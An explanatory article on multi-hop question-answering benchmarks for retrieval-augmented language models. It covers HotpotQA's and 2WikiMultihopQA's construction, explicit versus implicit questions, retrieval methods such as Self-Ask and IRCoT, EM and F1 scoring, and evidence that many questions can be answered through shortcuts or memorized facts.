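# Multi-hop question benchmarks for retrieval-augmented language models: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and the gap between explicit and implicit reasoning

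## Multi-hop questions, retrieval and written reasoning

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require finding and combining facts from several passages of text. Researchers use such questions to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular models that receive passages from a search engine together with the question. The best-known test sets, or benchmarks, are HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultihopQA (2020), StrategyQA (2021) and Bamboogle (2022), all based largely on Wikipedia. The wording of a question usually lays out the steps to its answer in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, whereas in StrategyQA the reader has to use common sense to work out what to look up.

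This difference in wording goes with a large difference in how much a search engine helps. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B the top Google result for each step. Its scores rose sharply on 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle and fell a little on StrategyQA. The model was small even for 2023, so the size of the effect may not hold for later models.

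### Hops and bridge entities

A hop is one step of finding or recalling a fact on the way to an answer. The standard example comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The first hop leads from the band to Thom Yorke, and the second leads from Yorke to his date of birth. The question doesn't name Yorke, but one needs his name to look up the date. Yang and colleagues call him the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that links the first fact to the second. *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, still uses the term, along with the Radiohead example.

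A multi-hop question's decomposition is the list of simpler questions it breaks into. Here it would be "Who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?" followed by "When was #1 born?", where #1 stands for the answer to the first question. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), who introduced StrategyQA in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, define a single step as either a question that a short piece of text can answer or a logical operation on earlier answers, such as a comparison. By this definition, the number of hops depends on the available text as well as the question. If the article on Radiohead gave Yorke's birthday beside his name, the question would need only one lookup.

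Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" takes two lookups and a comparison, and neither lookup needs the result of the other, so a mistake about sharks doesn't affect the search for crabs. In a chain with a bridge entity, a mistake about the bridge misdirects every later lookup.

### Explicit and implicit questions

Geva and colleagues compare the questions "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" and "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The answer to both is no, because Aristotle died in 322 BC and laptops appeared in the late twentieth century. The wording of the first question shows that the reader needs to compare Aristotle's lifetime with the laptop's date of invention, while a reader of the second has to work that out. A multi-hop question is explicit if its wording states the steps needed to answer it, and implicit if the reader must infer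 them.

Language varies too much for an exact definition, and Geva and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. Write out the decomposition. If the words of the question, their inflected forms and function words such as "who" and "of" are enough for it, the question is explicit. If the decomposition needs new content words, the question is implicit. Some of their own examples, with the steps paraphrased, show how the rule sorts questions:

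| Question | Steps | New content words |
|---|---|---|
| Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire? | Name the female star; check whether Cruise married her | None |
| Did the Battle of Peleliu or the Seven Days Battles last longer? | Find how long each lasted; pick the longer | None |
| Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery? | Find the battery's material and its melting point; compare with the temperature a microwave reaches | Material, point, temperature |
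| Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami? | Find the penguin's habitat; list the conditions there; check them against Miami | Habitat, conditions |

The available text must also be able to answer each step of a decomposition. People who wrote decompositions for StrategyQA sometimes stayed close to the question's wording and produced steps such as listing the items Aristotle used, then checking whether a laptop is among them. Those steps add almost no vocabulary, but the first can't be answered because no Wikipedia article lists Aristotle's belongings.

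The evidence for an implicit question is also harder to find, because it uses different vocabulary from the question and a search engine has only the question to work from. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has little overlap with a paragraph that gives the years of Aristotle's life. The explicit version, "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", is much closer to the sentences that answer it. *LakeQA* (2026), a benchmark built on a very large collection of data, still uses this distinction and classifies HotpotQA as explicit multi-hop reasoning.

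The word "implicit" has two other confusing senses in related work. Researchers who study temporal reasoning call "when the laptop was invented" an implicit temporal expression because it identifies a time by an event rather than a date, even though the phrase appears in the standard example of an explicit question.

The other sense concerns the model's output. Many models write out reasoning steps before their answer, which is called chain of thought. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit reasoning" to mean that a model carries out the steps internally and prints only the answer. "Latent reasoning" is a less ambiguous name for this. It is independent of the question's wording, so a model can answer the Radiohead question without written steps and can also write out its reasoning about Aristotle and the laptop.

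### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model can state many facts from training alone. This knowledge is called parametric because it is stored in the model's parameters. It has gaps and goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model passages found by a search, so that it answers from them as well as from its parametric knowledge.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two parts. A retriever turned the question and each of 21 million chunks of Wikipedia into vectors, and picked the chunks whose vectors matched the question's best. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with a retrieved chunk and produced an answer. In one version the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ was

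$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the top few passages. The generator scores the answer once for each passage, and the sum weights each score by how well the retriever rated the passage. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, this system answered 44.5% correctly. The best comparison model that worked from memory alone managed 36.6%, with 11 billion parameters. Lewis and colleagues could also update what the system knew by swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia, with no retraining.

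A retrieval-augmented model can still draw on knowledge stored in its parameters. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' model still gave it 11.8% of the time. A correct answer after a search is therefore weak evidence that the search supplied it.

Lewis and colleagues trained retriever and generator together. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, showed that an unmodified model can do without this training. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and predicts each token from those before it. In the in-context form of RAG, the system puts the retrieved text in front of everything written so far, and the model predicts the next token from both:

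$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(x_i \mid [R_C(x_{<i});\, x_{<i}]\big).$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text so far, $R_C(x_{<i})$ is what a search of the collection $C$ returns for it, and the square brackets denote concatenation. The weights $\theta$ never change. Ram and colleagues repeated the search every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. This improved the model's predictions about as much as making it two to three times larger would.

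This formula does not distinguish good passages from bad ones, and every later token depends on the retrieved text even when that text is irrelevant to the question. Yoran and colleagues note that ordinary language models are not trained with retrieved passages, so some fragility is to be expected when a passage is irrelevant. The term "corrupted context" covers retrieved text that is irrelevant, incomplete, false or outdated for the question. *From Lookups to Lessons* (November 2026) still lists extra storage and slower, more expensive answers as drawbacks of using retrieval to supply facts beyond the training data.

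### Searching once, searching in a loop, and search agents

The simplest method searches once, using the question as the query, and then has the model answer. It easily fails when the question requires a chain of facts. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search for Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, finds its Wikipedia article, which does not say where it was made. The manufacturer was Mack Rides, a German company. A passage about Mack Rides would supply the country, but it shares almost no words with the question, so the search is unlikely to return it. The system has to identify the company in one step before it can search for the company's name in the next.

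Interleaved retrieval alternates between searching and reasoning for this reason. One common version uses the Self-Ask format, which the makers of Bamboogle introduced in 2022. The prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed layout, and the model continues in the same layout. In the version that Yoran and colleagues ran, the Radiohead question would go roughly like this:

1. The system searches with the original question and puts the result at the top of the prompt.
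2. The model writes that follow-up questions are needed, and then a sub-question: who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?
3. The system searches with that sub-question and adds the passage it finds.
4. The model writes an intermediate answer, Thom Yorke.
5. The model writes a new sub-question with the name filled in: when was Thom Yorke born? The system searches again, and the model answers again.
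6. The model writes "So the final answer is" and the date, which the system reads off.

The model may write a useless sub-question, the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. Any error at step 4 becomes part of the query at step 5.

Trivedi and colleagues give an example in which an error in the first hop makes the final answer wrong. The question, from 2WikiMultihopQA, asks for the father-in-law of Queen Hyo-jeong, a nineteenth-century queen of Korea. Her husband was King Heonjong, whose father was Crown Prince Hyomyeong. Answering without retrieval, GPT-3 wrote that her husband was King Gojong, then correctly named Gojong's father, Heungseon Daewongun. The second statement doesn't help answer the question because the bridge entity is wrong. A search at this stage would have retrieved accurate passages about the wrong king's father, making the answer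 look better supported without correcting it.

IRCoT, the method Trivedi and colleagues propose, runs a similar loop without sub-questions. It first searches with the question itself. The model then writes one sentence of a chain of thought, and the system uses that sentence as the next query. The model writes its next sentence using all the paragraphs retrieved so far. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps, and a separate pass over the collected paragraphs, at most 15 of them, produces the final answer. In the Korean example, GPT-3 identified the right husband from the search results and got the remaining steps right.

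Trivedi and colleagues measured the gain by counting how many gold passages, those the dataset marks as containing needed evidence, each method found. With GPT-3, IRCoT found a larger share of them than a single search did, by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA and 22.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Answer scores rose by 7.1 and 13.2 points. On another dataset, IIRC, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers did not improve, probably because GPT-3 already had the relevant facts in memory. The tests were also easier than searching the open web. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the system searched only a pool of the dataset's own paragraphs. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 model used, so the figures are dated, but the reason for the gain still applies. As in the Lost Gravity example, a search that uses only the question can miss a passage about something the question doesn't name, and a better model doesn't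 change that.

Self-Ask and IRCoT both follow fixed rules about when to search. In their survey *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast these rules with learned policies, where training shapes the choice of the next action. A search agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Deciding when to stop is hard because an agent that stops too early misses a hop, while one that continues runs more searches and retrieves more distractors, passages that resemble the question but do not supply the needed evidence.

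### Exact match, F1 and the value of a guess

Most of these benchmarks require a short answer, such as a name or a date, and score it automatically. The two usual measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset from Stanford. Exact match (EM) gives a point only if the whole answer matches a correct answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a correct answer.

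Suppose the gold answer, the one the dataset lists as correct, is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" and the model answers "5th Earl of Exeter". All four words of the prediction occur in the gold answer, so precision is 4/4, or 1. The gold answer has six words and the prediction covers four of them, so recall is 4/6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 4/6}{1 + 4/6} = 0.8.$$

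EM is 0, although the model named the right man. EM is just as strict with human answers. On *SQuAD*, they scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1, and most mismatches came from an inessential phrase that one person included and another left out.

F1 has the opposite fault of giving some wrong answers high scores. *MA-RAG* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating models, includes a question about the paternal grandfather of Edward de Vere, 17th Earl of Oxford. The correct answer is John de Vere, 15th Earl of Oxford. One of the wrong answers shown is John de Vere, 16th Earl of Oxford, who was Edward's father, so the chain stopped one hop short. Six of the seven words match, which gives an F1 of about 0.86, higher than the score for the correct answer naming the Earl of Exeter. Families that reuse names are common in questions about ancestry, so a high F1 on these questions can hide failures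 on the second hop, which the questions were meant to test.

StrategyQA avoids string matching because every answer is yes or no, but this makes guessing easier. Geva and colleagues kept the two answers balanced as they collected questions, so random guessing scores about 50%. On short-answer questions it scores close to zero. On *SQuAD*, for example, it gave 1.3% EM and 4.3% F1.

The different starting points distort comparisons between benchmarks. If a system can answer a share $k$ of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. A system that can answer 30% scores 65%. If better passages raise that share to 50%, it scores 75%, so a 20-point gain in what it can answer raises its score by only 10 points. On short-answer questions, nearly all of the 20 points would show. Part of any gap between explicit and implicit benchmarks in how much retrieval helps may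 therefore come from the scoring. This effect cannot explain a drop in the yes/no score, because halving a gain never turns it into a loss. Yoran and colleagues applied the same convention when a model never reached a final answer, giving it 0.5 on StrategyQA and 0 on every other dataset.

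## HotpotQA: two linked Wikipedia paragraphs

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Montreal institute Mila built HotpotQA because most reading tests at the time, including SQuAD, had questions that could be answered from a single sentence. The questions in existing multi-hop datasets had been generated from knowledge bases, which store facts under a fixed list of relations, and this limited what they could cover. The researchers wanted people to write each question from two Wikipedia articles and record which sentences supported the answer.

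### How the questions came about

In a pilot study, crowd workers received arbitrary sets of paragraphs, and for most sets it was hard to ask anything meaningful that joined them. Yang and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia's own links to find paragraphs that belonged together:

1. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from October 1, 2017, and worked with the first paragraph of each article, which usually holds many facts worth asking about.
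2. They built a graph with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* wherever the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. Such a link often expresses a relation, for example between a song and the film it appears in.
3. They limited *b* to a curated set of pages. Countries attract links from articles that have little in common, and workers struggle to write questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. Using 591 categories of popular pages, the researchers tried out sample pairs by hand and kept the categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question.
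4. About three times in four, the program picked a page *b* at random, then a link leading to it, and showed a worker both first paragraphs. The worker wrote a question that was supposed to need both.
5. Otherwise the program picked two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker wrote a question comparing them.
6. In both cases the worker marked the sentences that determine the answer. The dataset calls these the supporting facts.

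Some of the comparison questions had to have a yes/no answer, because a question that asks which of two things fits a description can sometimes be answered from one article. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

One bridge question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". Answering it requires identifying the member and then finding his former band. According to the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, a rock band from Seattle, frontman Andrew Wood died days before the planned release of "Apple", the band's debut album. The other paragraph is about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, and identifies Wood as its lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked five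 supporting sentences, three about Mother Love Bone and two about the album.

Wood is the bridge entity because answering the question requires identifying him, but the question doesn't name him. The hyperlink connecting the two paragraphs leads to Mother Love Bone, which the question does name, so the bridge entity can differ from the linked page. The album paragraph describes Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone" and mentions his death, so a reader who sees only that paragraph can guess Malfunkshun without having heard of "Apple".

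### Keeping the hard questions for testing

The workers produced 112,779 valid questions. They could earn bonuses for writing the most questions or writing them fastest, and some mostly wrote questions that needed only one paragraph. Yang and colleagues read three to ten questions from each of the most prolific workers, who had together written over 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, all of that worker's questions went into an "easy" training set of 18,089 questions.

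They then had a question-answering model attempt the rest, training it on two thirds of the questions and testing it on the other third, in rotation. The 56,814 questions it answered correctly and with high confidence, 60% of the total it attempted, became the "medium" training set. Of the remaining 37,876 "hard" questions, 15,661 went into training, and the others formed a development set and two test sets of 7,405 questions each.

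The test questions are therefore the ones a 2018 model failed to answer, and may not be those that most need two hops. In samples they checked by hand, the researchers judged 93.3% of medium questions and 92.0% of development-set questions to be multi-hop.

### Ten passages or all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs the worker used to write the question, and eight are distractors that were retrieved with tf-idf, using the question as the query. Tf-idf scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find its evidence among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total.

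The 2018 baseline was a neural network of the kind then used on SQuAD. For the full-wiki setting, Yang and colleagues ran a tf-idf search and passed the top ten paragraphs to the same network. It read ten paragraphs in either setting, but in the full-wiki setting nothing guaranteed that the gold passages were among them. On the development set, its F1 scores were:

| Questions | Distractor setting | Full-wiki setting |
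|---|---|---|
| All | 58.3 | 34.4 |
| Bridge | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| Comparison | 55.1 | 50.7 |

Almost all of the loss occurs on bridge questions. A comparison question such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" includes both players' names, so a search for its words tends to find both articles. A bridge question usually leaves out one of the names it depends on. Across both types, the average gold passage ranked about 315th in the search results, and the network read only the top ten.

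The network was also weak at reading. It reached an F1 of 63.6 when given only the two gold passages and 67.0 when given only the supporting sentences. Human F1 was much higher, at 91.4. To measure it, Yang and colleagues collected answers from at least three more workers for each of 1,000 sampled questions and compared the original worker's answer with the closest new one.

They also wanted to penalize a system that gives the right answer on the wrong evidence. Each system therefore has to list its supporting sentences, and joint F1 combines the two tasks. One multiplies the answer's precision $p_a$ by the sentence list's precision $p_s$, does the same with the recalls $r_a$ and $r_s$, and takes the harmonic mean of the two products:

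$$\frac{2\,(p_a p_s)(r_a r_s)}{p_a p_s + r_a r_s}.$$

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" but lists only the two sentences about the album. The answer and the list's precision are perfect, but the list covers only two of the five supporting sentences, a recall of 0.4. Joint F1 is then $2 \times 0.4 / 1.4$, or about 0.57. The baseline's joint F1 averaged 40.9% in the distractor setting and 17.7% in the full-wiki setting, against 82.6% for people. Joint F1 is stricter than answer F1, but it can't show how a system arrived at its answer, because the system may find the answer through a shortcut and pick out the supporting sentences separately.

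### How many questions need two hops?

Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand, and judged that 6 could be answered from one paragraph and 2 had no answer. Of the others, 42 were chains through a bridge entity and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 asked for something with several properties, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One gold passage lists former Pirates players and the other gives Dave Parker's nickname. Confirming the answer strictly requires both passages, but anyone who finds the nickname can answer without the list of players.

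A stricter test is to hide one of the two paragraphs that a question is supposed to require. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, gave graduate students 200 bridge questions. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4. Other students, who saw only nine because one gold paragraph was removed, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then went through 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough. They set aside 4 with wrong or ambiguous answers and sorted the rest:

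| Category | Share | Example | Why one paragraph is or isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | Several universities appear among the ten paragraphs |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position |
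| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also known as the father of modern American shipbuilding | The company had a single founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | One sentence contains everything |

The 27% depends on which distractors come with each question, and with a sample of 100 questions its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The 35% with weak distractors might also need two hops if the other paragraphs contained more plausible candidates, which would raise the total to 62%. The last two categories, 34% together, need one hop whatever the distractors are. That is still far above Yang and colleagues' 6%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because their sample included comparison questions.

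Models can take the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues built one from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and had it read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model proposed an answer and estimated the likelihood that the paragraph contained no answer. The system returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score, so it never combined information from two paragraphs. It had an F1 of 67.1 on the development set, when the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.8 on the hidden test set. The model still scored 52.1 when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. For example, "What government position was held" is often enough to pick out the one paragraph that mentions a government position.

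Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them and found that 45% always need both paragraphs, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" On these the single-paragraph model scored 54.5, close to chance for a choice between two options. Another 36% need one paragraph or both, depending on the facts. "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" takes one lookup if the first is not a magazine, and two if it is. The model scored 70.5 on the 17% that need only one paragraph, which resemble the Iron Maiden question.

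In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) had models score each sentence independently and pick one that contained the answer. On HotpotQA, a random choice succeeds 5.4% of the time, while a simple model scored 45.4% and a stronger one 57.2%. One question asks for the head-office city of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but one passage contains the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." This sentence shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it without using the link to the family. Chen and Durrett point out that the test is somewhat generous, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model only had to find the sentence.

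They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine randomly chosen names from the passages to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, while the same kind of model with access to the passages scored 70.0%. Random options are easy to rule out because many are the wrong type, so the result is weak evidence about the original dataset. It suggests, though, that HotpotQA's short-answer format prevents some guessing.

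### Asking the sub-questions separately

A system that answers a two-hop question by reasoning through both hops should also be able to answer the sub-question for each hop. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, tested this on 1,000 bridge questions in the distractor setting. A program split each question into two sub-questions, and annotators corrected the splits and discarded questions that didn't need two hops. Three leading systems of the time then answered the full question and both sub-questions.

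To answer one question, a system must find the year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. One system answered 1999, but when asked for the film it gave *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film whose article was among the distractors. It had probably found the year by matching "Guns N' Roses" to the passage about the band's song.

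Scored by exact match, the systems missed at least one sub-question in 49.8% to 60.4% of the cases where they answered the full question correctly. Exact match accounts for part of this because it rejects "City of Angels" when the key has "City of Angels (film)". Tang and colleagues also used a looser rule that accepts close matches, which lowers the range to between 38% and 49%. Under either rule, the systems got both sub-questions right but the full question wrong in only 3% to 5% of all examples.

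The failures show that a correct final answer was poor evidence that a system could find the bridge entity, but they don't prove that the system skipped a hop every time. These systems may have failed on short questions simply because they had trained on long, two-part ones. Two of the three did worst on the second sub-question, even though it names the bridge entity and should be the easiest.

### Why a shortcut may fail over all of Wikipedia

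Min and colleagues give the example of a question about a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which asks for the former name of the animal it protects. The animal is the bonobo, once called the pygmy chimpanzee. In the distractor setting, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and the other nine are about reserves, islands and similar places, so a reader can copy the animal's former name without using the paragraph about the reserve. Wikipedia as a whole has articles on many animals with former names, and the only way to choose among them is to find out which one the reserve protects.

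A second obstacle comes before that choice. As in the Lost Gravity example, a search with the question's words misses a necessary article, in this case the one on the bonobo. In the distractor setting, the dataset already gives the reader that article.

Min and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much each obstacle lowers the score. The single-paragraph model scored 67.1 with the usual ten paragraphs. With 500 paragraphs from a search and the gold passages added, it scored 53.1, so the extra candidates lowered the score by about 14 points. Without the added gold passages, it scored 39.1, another 14 points lower. The shortcut still works fairly often with 500 candidates, and much of the difficulty of the full-wiki setting comes from the search.

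Min and colleagues tried to fix this with better distractors. From the top 50 search results for each question, they chose the eight that their model scored highest. The model's F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After training on distractors chosen the same way, it recovered to 60.1 while still reading one paragraph at a time, apparently because it had learned to recognize other cues.

### Current scores and memorized answers

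Later models can also bypass the passages by remembering the facts. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with several methods of retrieval and with none:

| Method | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 39.5 | 53.2 |
| One search with the question | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Self-Ask, one search per sub-question | 57.5 | 72.2 |
| GRASP | 63.1 | 77.2 |
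| IRCoT with the retriever HippoRAG2 | 67.8 | 80.7 |

GRASP splits the question into sub-questions and gives each to a separate agent, which searches a graph of short statements extracted from the passages. HippoRAG2 also searches a graph, but of subject-relation-object facts. All the searches covered only 9,811 passages, so they were much easier than the full-wiki setting of 2018.

Without any passages, Gemini scored well above the 34.4 that the 2018 baseline reached by searching Wikipedia. The samples differ, but the gap is large. Retrieval still added up to 28 points of EM. Most of the gain came from a single search with the original question, and searching separately for each sub-question added almost nothing to EM. That difference would probably be larger if most of these questions needed a search for a bridge entity that only the first hop reveals.

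Jenkins and colleagues attribute the high score without passages partly to HotpotQA's wide circulation, since models may have seen its questions and answers in training. They also point to its use of general Wikipedia knowledge, which would be part of the models' parametric knowledge anyway. Only the first is contamination in the strict sense, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. On MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset filtered to remove questions with shortcuts, the same model scored only 17.8 EM without passages.

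One way to correct for this is to give less credit for questions that a model can already answer. Jenkins and colleagues ask the model each question ten times without passages, take the share $r$ of correct answers, and give the question a weight of $-\log_2 r$. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten has a weight of 0.15, and one that it gets right once has a weight of 3.3. With correct answers weighted this way, GRASP used about 14,500 tokens per correct answer on HotpotQA, compared with about 26,400 for IRCoT with HippoRAG2, although GRASP answered fewer questions correctly.

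A more direct test removes part of the evidence after a model has answered correctly. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *REALHOP* with 300 HotpotQA questions and three 2026 models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. With all the passages, the models averaged 81.2% correct. When the researchers deleted the supporting sentences from one gold passage at a time, the average fell only to 69.7%. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text made no difference.

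When a model had first answered a question correctly, deleting a sentence from a gold passage made its answer wrong only 16.6% of the time. If every question needed both passages and the models had no other source, the figure would be close to 100%. But it doesn't measure the share of multi-hop questions, because a model that has memorized the missing fact can still combine it with the other one. The rest of the gold passage also remained and may have contained some of the deleted information. Tao and colleagues note that the test measures whether the answer stays correct, and that a model may have used the deleted sentence the first time and reached the answer another way the second.

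Their work on MuSiQue suggests that both memory and weak distractors contribute. On 73 of its questions, a deletion broke 23.3% of correct answers. The figure rose to 57.9% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones, so that models couldn't rely on memory, and spread some of the facts over several sentences. Adding complete but wrong chains leading to other answers raised it to 91.3%, while the models still answered 82.8% of the questions correctly with all the evidence present. Current models can evidently use both hops when a question requires both, but HotpotQA questions often don't.

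### Errors in the answer key

Some of the remaining errors on HotpotQA are faults in the dataset. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave random samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They found problems with up to 30% of the examples in the three reading-comprehension sets, which include HotpotQA. A small share of these examples had outright wrong answers, but most had questions so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer. The method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so the true rate may be higher.

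This makes differences between high scores hard to interpret. Jenkins and colleagues measured 67.8 EM, which looks low for a dataset they describe as increasingly seen as nearly solved. Some of the shortfall may come from valid answers that the answer key doesn't include.

The supporting-fact labels also have defects, though far fewer. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which translates the dataset, traced 50 missing records out of 23,066 to the original English files, which contained blank sentences or labels pointing past the end of the passage. These are about 0.2% of the records, so they hardly affect the scores.

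Other answers were correct when the workers wrote them but are now out of date. One question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and the gold passage, from 2017, lists his team as the Sacramento Kings. He left the Kings in 2022, so a system that found his current team on today's web would score zero.

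## 2WikiMultihopQA: questions generated from a knowledge graph

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions to require two paragraphs, but many could be answered from one. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a program to generate the questions instead. The program combined facts from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, with the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. It produced 192,606 questions, each with a record of the facts that lead to the answer.

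### From linked facts to a question

Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (New World, director, Alain Corneau). The triples form a graph, because the object of one can be the subject of another, and a path through the graph can become a multi-hop question. For a question with a bridge entity, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The program picks two triples that share an entity, $(e, r_1, e_1)$ and $(e_1, r_2, e_2)$. In one case $e$ is the 1995 film *New World*, $e_1$ is its director, Alain Corneau, and $e_2$ is Père Lachaise Cemetery, where Corneau is buried.
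2. It checks that the film's summary mentions Corneau, the bridge entity. Otherwise a reader couldn't get from the film to the director.
3. It checks that the film's summary does not contain the answer, because one paragraph would then be enough.
4. It checks that Corneau's summary does contain the answer.
5. It puts the film's title into a template for this pair of relations, which gives a question asking where the director of *New World* is buried.

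For a comparison question, the program takes two entities of the same kind and a relation that both have, such as date of birth. A bridge-comparison question follows a chain from each of two entities and compares the ends. The four types are very unequal in size. The two film questions in the table are paraphrased:

| Type | Questions | Example | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Where is the director of *New World* buried? | Two in a chain |
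| Comparison | 57,989 | Who is younger, Osita Chidoka or David Faurschou? | Two side by side |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Whose director is older, that of *The Woman Next Door* or that of *La Estatua de Carne*? | Two chains of two |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | Two in a chain |

### Inference questions leave out their steps

An inference question has the same kind of chain behind it as a compositional one, but a logical rule merges the two relations into one. The rule for the Lincoln question is

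$$(a, \text{mother}, b) \wedge (b, \text{father}, c) \Rightarrow (a, \text{maternal grandfather}, c).$$

Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and Wikidata lists her father as James Hanks, which is the answer. Ho and colleagues used 28 such rules. Other rules produce questions about mothers-in-law and aunts, and the earlier question about Queen Hyo-jeong's father-in-law has the same form.

Inference questions are an exception to the dataset's explicit label. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" breaks down into "Who is the mother of Abraham Lincoln?" and "Who is the father of #1?", but it doesn't contain the word "mother" or the word "father". By Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb, that makes it implicit. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes inference questions as requiring implicit reasoning through bridge facts that the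 question doesn't state.

These questions are only partly implicit. Anyone who knows what "maternal grandfather" means knows both steps and their order, whereas someone who knows what a laptop is must still work out that they need to look up when Aristotle died. A system could handle all of these questions by learning 28 definitions, though some of the definitions are ambiguous. Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023), in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models using Soft Prompts*, point to a question about Christopher Blom Paus's aunt, who could be his father's sister or his mother's.

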